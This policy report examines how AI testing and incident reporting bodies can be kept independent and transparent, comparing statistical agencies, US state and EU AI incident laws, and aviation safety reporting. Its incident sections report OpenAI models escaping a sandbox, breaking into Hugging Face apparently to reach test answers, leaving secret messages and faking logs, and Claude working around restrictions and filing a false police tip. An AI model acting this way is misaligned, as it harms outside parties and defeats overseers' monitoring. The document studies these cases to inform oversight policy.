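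A minister may still give directions about which statistical programs to run, but the chief statistician can insist on having them in writing and in public before acting on them. Only the full cabinet can issue directions on methods, and it must put them before Parliament. A government could still interfere, but it would have to defend doing so in public. By contrast, reporters had to learn of the June 2026 instruction to CAISI from unnamed sources.

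Britain gave its statistical office more independence from ministers. Under a 2007 law, the UK Statistics Authority reports directly to Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and it can publicly rebuke a minister for misusing figures. This independence did not guarantee good statistics. Response to the UK's main labor market survey fell so low that the Office for National Statistics, which the Authority oversees, suspended some of its employment estimates in October 2023. A government-commissioned review in 2025 blamed many of the office's problems on its own management. UK AISI lacks this independence from government, and ministers could replace its leaders without breaking any law about its independence.

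A strong law did not protect the head of Greece's statistical authority. Greece created the independent authority in 2010, after years of misreported deficits, and hired Andreas Georgiou from the International Monetary Fund to run it. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national income, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted the figure. Greek politicians accused him of inflating it to justify austerity, and prosecutors pursued him for years.

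The courts eventually dropped the charge that Georgiou had inflated the deficit. But in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for not putting the figure to a vote of the authority's board, and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. European standards give that decision to the head of the office so that nobody votes on a statistic. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial. Georgiou served his full five-year term, so a rule against early dismissal would not have helped him. He needed immunity for good-faith professional decisions, or at least someone to pay for his defense. A tester whose report costs an AI company billions might need the same protection.

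### Bodies that belong to the legislature

GAO's head, the comptroller general, has some of the best protection from dismissal in Washington. The president appoints the comptroller from a list that congressional leaders recommend, for a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the comptroller early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for stated causes. The Slaughter decision does not rule out this arrangement so long as the office does not execute the laws.

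The danger to an office in the legislative branch comes from Congress instead, as it did for the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, after GAO found several of the administration's funding freezes illegal. The final act kept GAO's funding flat. Being in the legislative branch doesn't always protect an office from the president, either. In May 2025 Trump fired Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress, a day after her office released a draft report on training AI with copyrighted works. The library is not purely legislative, though, because the president appoints its head and the Copyright Office does some executive work.

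GAO would be better at auditing an AI monitor than at replacing one. Its report on the jobs figures gave Congress a credible answer to the accusation against McEntarfer, but the audit ran from April 2024 to June 2026, and several generations of frontier models came out in that time. If GAO had access to CAISI's unpublished results, it could check yearly whether they match what the administration says about them.

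### The democratic case against insulation

Officials whom nobody can dismiss also make mistakes, and voters can't punish them for it. Chief Justice John Roberts rested much of the majority opinion in the Slaughter case on this point, arguing that the public knows whom to blame if the president controls everyone who exercises executive power. He added that agencies shielded from the president often become more dependent on Congress, so insulation may only change which politicians influence them.

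This objection is stronger for AI. If a monitor called a model dangerous, the model's developer could lose a great deal of money, and the finding would rest on judgments that experts dispute. Many of the people qualified to make those judgments have worked for AI companies or hold strong views on AI risk. An elected government therefore has a fair claim to supervise them.

The usual reply is Groshen's distinction between numbers and policy. A president who cares more about inflation than unemployment can act on that preference without altering the reported unemployment rate. Roberts's own argument also depends on independent measurement, because voters can hold a president responsible for the economy, or for a dangerous AI model, only if they have information that the president doesn't control.

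Policy and professional judgment are harder to separate for AI testing than for jobs statistics, because deciding which capabilities to test, or how much help to an attacker counts as dangerous, is partly a policy choice. Canada's law offers a workable division. Politicians choose the subjects and the budget, professionals choose the methods and release the results, and any political override is public. Under such a law, an administration could still tell CAISI to stop testing Chinese models for propaganda, but the director could require the administration to put the instruction in writing and publish it.

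## Collecting the data: voluntary access, compulsory reports and AI incidents

Even a director with full control over methods and release dates depends on people outside the agency for the facts. A government can ask people for those facts or compel them to answer. Canada did both in its census within ten years, with much the same questions, so comparing the results gives unusually clear evidence of how much difference compulsion makes.

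### Canada's voluntary census form

In 2006, one in five Canadian households had to fill in a long census form on subjects such as income, housing and language. Stephen Harper's Conservative government made the long form voluntary in 2010, citing concerns about personal freedom, according to Global News' *Loss of census hits data in Tory heartland*. Statistics Canada expected many people to ignore the replacement, the National Household Survey, so it sent the survey to one in three households. A Liberal government restored the compulsory form in November 2015, the day after taking office.

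The long-form response rate fell from 93.5% in 2006 to 68.6% in 2011, according to Community Development Halton (2013), a social research group in Ontario. It reached 97.8% in 2016, according to a Statistics Canada letter published by the Statistical Society of Canada. The health data catalogue GHDx gives 96.9% in its entry *Canada Population and Housing Census 2016*, perhaps because Statistics Canada later discarded some incomplete forms. The Government of Canada's *2016 Census response rate exceeds 98 percent* (2016) gives 98.4%, but that figure also covers the short form. The dispute had made the census famous by 2016, which may have raised the response rate that year. The drop of about 25 percentage points between 2006 and 2011 is therefore a better estimate of the effect of compulsion than the rise between 2011 and 2016.

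Sending out more forms could not make up for the refusals. The error in a survey's average equals the share of people who don't answer, multiplied by the difference in averages between those who answer and those who don't. Suppose that households that answer earn $80,000 on average and the rest earn $60,000. If 31% don't answer, the survey overstates average income by $6,200, however many forms are sent. If 2% don't answer, it overstates it by $400. John Brewster, then president of the Statistical Society of Canada, told Maclean's in *The data will almost certainly be biased* that nobody yet knew the size or even the direction of the bias.

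Statistics Canada withheld the voluntary survey's standard results for any municipality where non-response reached 50%. It published results for 3,439 of the 4,567 municipalities large enough to report on, according to its *Data dissemination for NHS standard products*. Those 3,439 held 96.6% of the survey's target population, so the other 1,128 were mostly small. In Saskatchewan, only 57% of municipalities got results. Many of the gaps were in the rural west, where Harper's party was strong. The cut-off for the 2006 long form had been 25%, which even the voluntary survey's national non-response rate of 26.1% would have exceeded. The voluntary survey also cost $22 million more than the form it replaced, according to Yalnizyan's *National Household Survey provides blurred look at housing*.

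Unlike AI monitors, Statistics Canada could see who was missing from its voluntary survey and correct for some of the differences, because every household still had to answer the short census form.

### The US greenhouse gas reports

A government can also withdraw a duty to report after many years. In a spending act for fiscal 2008, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a rule requiring large sources of greenhouse gases to report their emissions. More than 8,000 emitters and suppliers in 47 categories now report every year, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026).

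In September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories, starting with 2025 emissions. The proposal would suspend reporting for the remaining category, oil and gas, until 2034. EPA argued that the program had no material effect on its core mission. Congress had ordered EPA to write a rule but had not specified in the spending act which industries must report or for how long.

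Companies were due to report their 2025 emissions by 31 March 2026. A month before that date, EPA moved the deadline to 30 October to give itself time to decide on its proposal. The National Association of Manufacturers had requested the delay, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. The proposal was still not final on 13 October, according to Jones (2026), *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*, so companies still had to report by 30 October unless EPA acted first. Although it was not yet law, the proposal had already delayed the public data by seven months.

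Many of the companies that had to report wanted the program to continue. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, found that oil and gas companies publicly urged EPA to keep the program while lobbying to weaken a new method for counting methane. One industry consultant had predicted that the method would raise some companies' reported emissions by four to ten times. A company can sincerely support compulsory reporting and still resist a definition that makes it report more. This could also be true of an AI developer that endorses an incident law.

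### Access to models for testing

CAISI's testing agreements have the same weakness as Canada's voluntary survey, and the small number of developers makes it worse. Statistics Canada could lose nearly a third of households and still publish a usable national estimate, but if a single frontier developer refused testing, CAISI could miss some of the world's most capable models. A company also has the strongest reason to refuse or delay testing when it expects a bad result.

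CAISI can still test open-weight models without permission. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so the public evidence is disproportionately about them. The review process in Trump's June 2026 executive order does not correct this imbalance, because it too is voluntary.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had made some reporting compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

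The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have made these reports quarterly. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government lost its compulsory count of large training runs after little more than a year, but the voluntary testing agreements survived.

Compulsion also has drawbacks. A reluctant company can still report a figure correctly, but a good test of a frontier model needs the developer's help. A company compelled to give access might provide only the standard product, with its safeguards on, and answer technical questions slowly. The EU is now trying to combine compulsion with cooperation. The Commission has the legal power to demand access, and the EU also has a code of practice, which the developers helped to draft and most have signed. The code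 recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, according to METR (2026).

Relying on companies' goodwill produced very little data on incidents. In November 2025, shortly before the first state law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company had written only that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

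### Incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first US law to make AI developers report incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and in March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois passed a third such law, SB 315, in mid-2026.

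All three laws use much the same definition of a critical safety incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists its four parts:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
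4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a crime or cyberattack largely on its own, or evades control. Only the fourth part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which concerns deception by a model, covers a warning sign before anyone is harmed. The legislature narrowed that part too, by requiring that the deception also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to the wording quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

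The table sets these laws beside the EU's.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
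| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Public summary | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly from January 2029 | None required |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For other incidents, California gives developers 15 days from the day they discover the incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's 72 hours start once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company there can't wait for its own investigation to finish.

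New York's regulators can also write rules under the RAISE Act, while California's agencies can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Rulemaking is faster than legislation, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But it also gives a future governor's appointees some room to narrow the reporting duty without a legislative vote.

California's law requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but according to METR's summary, the civil penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small laboratory that trained a very capable model could fail to report incidents without facing a fine under this law.

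California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries may prove more useful than the state's incident reports because they could warn the state about a model that no customer has yet used. But they are confidential, and the office's yearly public report is only required to cover critical safety incidents.

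The first of these public reports may reveal little. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. State agencies may also never have filed about 30% of the recurring reports that the legislature requires. Even a report published on time could record no incidents, and readers could not tell whether the models were safe, the definition of an incident was too narrow or companies had failed to report incidents.

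In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and conclude that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Incident reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws because its duties generally begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office can also add models below the EU threshold or exempt models above it. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

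The code of practice sets deadlines for this. According to METR, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must describe the chain of events and the root cause, whereas California's form requires only a short, plain description.

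OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

European officials should therefore learn more than American ones, and sooner. But the European public may learn less, because neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to publish the incident reports, an anonymized summary or even a yearly count.

### Federal attempts to override the states

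The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and has sought to override it. A president cannot override, or preempt, state law by executive order. Preemption requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation made under such an act, or a court's finding that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He singled out laws that force developers to disclose or report information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. Officials could try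 to apply that description to incident reporting. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework.

In August 2026, KPMG still considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three state laws. Congress has not passed a preemption statute, so SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect in January. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three laws already form a coherent system similar to the EU's. This gives companies one set of rules to follow, which weakens the complaint that states are creating a patchwork.

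The states also let federal rules replace part of their own. Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer could then follow that standard instead, even if it did not require reports to California. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, according to KPMG.

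The provision spares companies from filing the same report twice. The federal standard must match California's reporting requirements, but the clause doesn't require the federal agency to publish anything. If developers reported to a federal office that then stopped publishing, as CAISI did in June 2026, California would have no reports of its own to summarize for the public. The state office could avoid this by designating only federal rules that also require copies to be sent to the state.

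### The models that broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. To get an accurate measure, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. It ran the test in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test.

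Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, published an investigation based on access that OpenAI had granted. They found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

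California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about three of the four parts of the definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth part is more debatable. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. An agent that fakes its logs is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. OpenAI could still reply that the deception didn't show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase no court has interpreted. A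 spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local only that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

New York's law was not yet in force, but the answer would probably have been the same if it had been, because its definition matches California's. The answer might have been different under earlier proposals. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted without a user's request. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack. New York's legislature had passed similar language before Hochul's amendment replaced it.

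In Europe, OpenAI probably had to report. The code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and that rule fits an attack on another company's servers better than anything in the state laws. OpenAI might object that the Act does not cover models used only for research before they reach the market. That could exclude the unreleased model, but is unlikely to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol if European customers could already use it. The AI Office could not impose fines in July because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but did not name them.

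None of these laws would have informed the public promptly. Californians would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymized summary, and Europeans might never have seen a report. People learned of the attack because the victim noticed it and published an account. If the models had broken into a company with weaker defenses or less interest in publicity, OpenAI alone would have decided whether to disclose the break-in.

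The METR and Redwood report doesn't fully replace an official inquiry. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation that can go further.

In August, OpenAI itself asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its support helps, but as with methane, the definition it would accept matters most.

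There are good reasons to exclude behavior that stays inside a test. Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to find and fix it, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result. A small state office could also receive more harmless reports than it can handle. These reasons don't apply when a model gets into someone else's computer system, so a law could still require a report whenever that happens. Such a rule would be easy to apply because nobody would have to estimate a catastrophic risk first.

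### The actions that Anthropic disclosed in October

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

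In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and *The Business Times*.

None of the four laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip. The tip injured nobody and did no serious damage, and making a false statement to the police does not count as deceiving the developer. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models. If Haiku 4.5's training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model under the state laws, and California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold. The laws probably would not cover the other actions Anthropic described either, unless one of them did far more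 damage than Anthropic believes.

A stricter deadline would not have prevented the delay, because the state deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred. A company that doesn't watch its models closely can take two months to notice an incident and still report it on time. Laws could deal with this by adding a duty to monitor, which would require developers to keep and review logs of what their models do online.

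Other incidents became public in similar ways. Meta disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May. SB 53 covered none of these incidents, according to Mission Local. OpenAI may have had to report the German case to the AI Office, but the public has no way to check whether it did.

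The public record of AI incidents in 2026 therefore depends mostly on which companies chose to disclose them and which victims noticed. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, though it may also have happened at other companies. Canada had a similar problem with missing responses, but its compulsory short form could reveal who was missing, and AI incident reporting has no equivalent. Counting disclosures would therefore make the most candid companies look the most dangerous.

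### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

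The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and controllers to report dangerous situations. Few people wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, mostly with FAA funding.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a form describing what happened, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts who know aviation read the report and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. The analysts also remove details that could identify the people involved, such as the airline and the exact date.

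If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the source. NASA publishes many reports in a searchable database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter. It has received more than two million reports and has never identified a reporter who was entitled to confidentiality.

Reporters get limited immunity in return. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. It can still find out about a violation in another way, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their license if four conditions hold:

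- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The system supplements compulsory reporting. Airlines must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board investigates and publishes its findings. Lawmakers have introduced similar compulsory reporting for AI events that have already done severe harm, but they have not set up a voluntary system for reporting close calls.

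The closest equivalent in the state laws is whistleblower protection. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees who warn officials about a catastrophic danger. But a whistleblower has to believe something is seriously wrong, and usually accuses an employer. An engineer who left a test environment badly configured and wants to warn other laboratories needs protection for admitting an ordinary mistake. California's office doesn't have to review reports from members of the public, and SB 53 offers no immunity to a developer that reports its own failure.

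The aviation system's anonymity and immunity would be hard to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name and an airline usually hides the source. With only a few frontier developers, a description of a model's escape could identify the company. A collector could combine several incidents or delay publication to protect the source, but the reports would be somewhat less detailed and useful. Immunity is also harder to justify for a rich company than for a pilot, although a law could protect individual employees and leave the company liable.

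Protected reports also would not show whether AI incidents were becoming more common, because people choose whether to file them. NASA warns users of its own database about this limitation. Regulators would still need compulsory reports of a clearly defined kind of event, such as every unauthorized entry into an outside computer system, to compare counts from year to year.

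## Publication: release rules, political clearance and classification

Several people can stop a test result or an incident summary after an analyst has finished it. For a US government test of a frontier model, the path to a public page usually looks something like this:

1. The testers write up the result and colleagues check it. The director can ask for more work or shelve it.
2. The developer reads the draft for trade secrets. If it lent the model under a confidentiality agreement, it may be able to withhold consent.
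3. Security officials decide whether any of the report is classified.
4. The parent agency and its department clear the report, often through their press offices.
5. The White House may ask to see a report that bears on a current dispute.
6. Web staff post the report. Officials can still have it taken down, as they did with CAISI's announcement of its testing agreements in May 2026.

An official who blocks a report during technical or security review must at least allege an error or a danger, but a department or the White House can hold a report without giving a reason. US economic statistics skip most of these steps because of rules that date back to a dispute under President Nixon.

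### How the United States releases economic figures

In 1971 critics accused Nixon's administration of misusing its public comments on new unemployment figures. According to the Federal Register (2008), Congress responded with monthly hearings on the figures, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* explains that the directive now covers 36 major economic indicators and that the responsible agency must publish each one on a date set in advance. OMB published the 2026 calendar in September 2025.

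The rules also limit early access and comment. White House economic officials receive the monthly jobs report the afternoon before its release and sign agreements to keep it confidential. Executive branch officials may not comment publicly until at least 30 minutes after the release, Fortune (2026) reported. The public therefore has the figures before officials can praise or attack them.

These rules are hardest to enforce against presidents. At 8:20 p.m. on 8 January 2026, Trump posted a chart containing jobs figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was due to release the next morning. A White House official called this an "inadvertent public disclosure", according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, said that such breaches can bring fines or even jail, but that earlier offenders had mostly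 faced little punishment, Newsday reported. The post may have given some traders a 12-hour advantage, but it didn't keep the figures from anyone. An official who first sees a figure the afternoon before its release also has very little time to get it changed.

### Why a fixed calendar makes suppression visible

If an office publishes whenever it is ready, outsiders can't tell whether a month without a report means that it tested nothing, is still checking its results, or was told to stop. If it has promised a report for 8:30 on a particular Friday and none appears, reporters will immediately ask why.

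A release calendar may have helped in August 2025, when Trump fired the BLS commissioner only after the bureau had published the figures he disliked. If he had held them back, everyone waiting for them would have known at once. CAISI had no calendar, so outsiders still can't tell how many of its reports are late.

Developers release models at irregular times, so an AI monitor can't exactly copy the release calendar for jobs statistics. It could promise a report within 30 days of each frontier model's public release, and a trends report on two fixed dates a year. If the testers needed longer, they could announce a new date and explain the delay.

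### The 2024 trust rule and its status

In October 2024 the Office of Management and Budget wrote similar protections into a regulation covering 16 federal statistical agencies and units, which statisticians call the trust rule. The regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), requires each agency to publish the dates of its regular releases before the calendar year begins and to announce the dates of irregular releases as soon as it sets them. If an agency changes a date, it must explain the change publicly and in detail.

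The rule also restricts the departments that house these agencies. A department may not require an agency to clear the content of its statistics with outside officials, and department staff may not comment on the data before release. The department must let the agency choose its own methods and control its own website.

The trust rule was still on the government's list of current policies, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, in August 2026. But there is little to enforce it if a department disobeys. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* (Wogan, 2025) reports that Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, asked at a November 2025 event what the consequences of noncompliance would be. The rule sets no penalty, but it provides for reviews by departments' inspectors general, starting no earlier than 10 December 2026, and for public lists of their recommendations.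 *Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) found that inspectors general are completing fewer audits than before. In 2025 OMB also withheld funding from the council that is supposed to write their instructions for these reviews.

So far, the agencies have maintained regular publication better than staffing. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Midyear Update* that most of the 13 main agencies, though not the education center, were still publishing regularly in July 2026. Some agencies now publish less detail on small areas or groups.

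The agencies have had less success in keeping control of their methods. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion", which protects people's privacy by making small random changes to published figures. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research and Federal* (2026) called the order unprecedented as far as its staff knew. The trust rule leaves that decision to the statistical agencies, and the order took effect immediately, without public comment. The department did have a respectable argument for the ban, because critics have long complained that the technique distorts counts for small places.

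Neither CAISI nor NIST is among the 16 bodies that the rule covers. OMB can recognize new ones, but CAISI would be a poor fit because a qualifying unit must work mainly for statistical purposes. The law defines these as describing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them, and a useful AI evaluation names the model, which identifies its developer. Congress would therefore have to write the same protections into CAISI's own statute.

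### Early access in Britain

British ministers have kept more control over early access to official statistics than over the rest of the release process. The 2007 law that created the UK Statistics Authority lets it write a code of practice for official statistics, but leaves the rules on early access to ministers. Their 2008 order for England generally allows named officials to see figures up to 24 hours before publication. The head of the Office for National Statistics decided to end early access to his office's figures from July 2017, except in special circumstances. Other departments could continue, and in June 2026 the Department for Education (2026) still listed the 2008 order among the rules it follows.

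The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, released on 30 October 2025, makes equal access one of its built-in principles, but it can't override the 2008 order. The new edition is also meant to be easier for bodies outside official statistics to adopt voluntarily. UK AISI could adopt it and publish a list of everyone who sees its results early. A minister can prepare an answer with 24 hours' early access, whereas a month would also leave time to press for a softer report.

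### The health journal that missed an issue

The *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR), the journal of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had no comparable legal protection and relied instead on strong custom. CDC scientists and career officials examined each paper closely, but political appointees usually left the content alone. The journal had appeared without interruption since 1952.

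On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, acting health secretary Dorothy Fink sent a memo telling federal health agencies to publish no document "until it has been reviewed and approved by a presidential appointee". KFF Health News quoted the memo in *Trump Administration’s Halt of CDC’s Weekly Scientific Report Stalls Bird Flu Studies*. The CDC described the halt as a short pause while the new team set up a review process. The weekly report did not appear that week, for the first time in the agency's history, according to the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

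A new administration can reasonably want a few days to learn what its agencies are about to announce, but the pause held up research on a bird flu outbreak that was still spreading. One study had tested 150 cattle veterinarians for past infection, another examined whether dairy workers had infected their pet cats, and a third looked at traces of the virus in wastewater.

The journal resumed publication on 6 February without any of the three. CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* reports that career officials repeatedly asked to publish them and were refused. Acting CDC director Susan Monarez instead relayed an order to find research on the health risks of wildfires, days after Trump criticized California's governor over the fires there. Scientists hurried to find some, and several officials said they complied because they feared for their jobs.

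The veterinarian study came out on 13 February, about three weeks late. Three of the 150 veterinarians had antibodies showing recent infection, and none of the three had noticed symptoms. This was evidence that doctors were missing infections, and health officials could have used it in January.

Because issues were due weekly, readers could spot a missing one immediately, but they could not tell from the schedule which studies officials had removed from later issues. Outside researchers who had worked on those studies and CDC staff who talked to reporters disclosed the removals. An AI monitor should therefore name the specific reports it plans to publish in its calendar, such as a hacking evaluation of a particular model.

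Officials had interfered more quietly during Trump's first term. Congressional investigators found that political appointees altered or delayed five of the journal's reports on COVID-19 in 2020. In a report on an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia, the CDC kept the data but cut remarks on what the findings meant for schools. Checking publications against a release calendar would not have revealed the cut, because the report still appeared.

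### A vaccine study blocked over its method

In April 2026 the health department stopped the journal from publishing a study of COVID-19 vaccines. The study had found that during the previous winter vaccination cut emergency visits and hospital stays among healthy adults by about half, according to *CDC blocks release of study on COVID vaccine effectiveness* (Stobbe, 2026). A department spokesman said officials disputed the study's method.

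The method compares patients who are all ill enough to seek care. Suppose one in five patients who test positive for COVID-19 is vaccinated, compared with one in three who test negative. The odds of vaccination are 1 to 4 in the first group and 1 to 2 in the second. The ratio of these odds is one half, so the estimated effectiveness is 50%. Comparing only people who sought care is supposed to remove much of the bias that arises because vaccinated people may visit doctors more readily.

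Officials objected that earlier infections, behavior and differences in who seeks care, all of which can bias such a study, could still affect the result. Fiona Havers, a doctor formerly at the CDC, replied that the method was built to deal with differences in seeking care, and that earlier infection mattered less now that most Americans had had the virus. She added that officials had proposed no realistic and ethical way to get the same estimates in real time. Leading medical journals had published papers that used the method.

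Havers had the stronger argument. The officials named weaknesses common to all studies that use this method, but did not explain why those weaknesses disqualified this one. Scientists normally publish such a study with its limitations and let others criticize it. Officials could easily block AI evaluations in the same way, because testers still disagree about how many attempts a model should get or how much help to give it. An agency could protect itself by publishing its methods before it has any results. An official who later objected to a method would then have to explain why it had been acceptable for earlier models.

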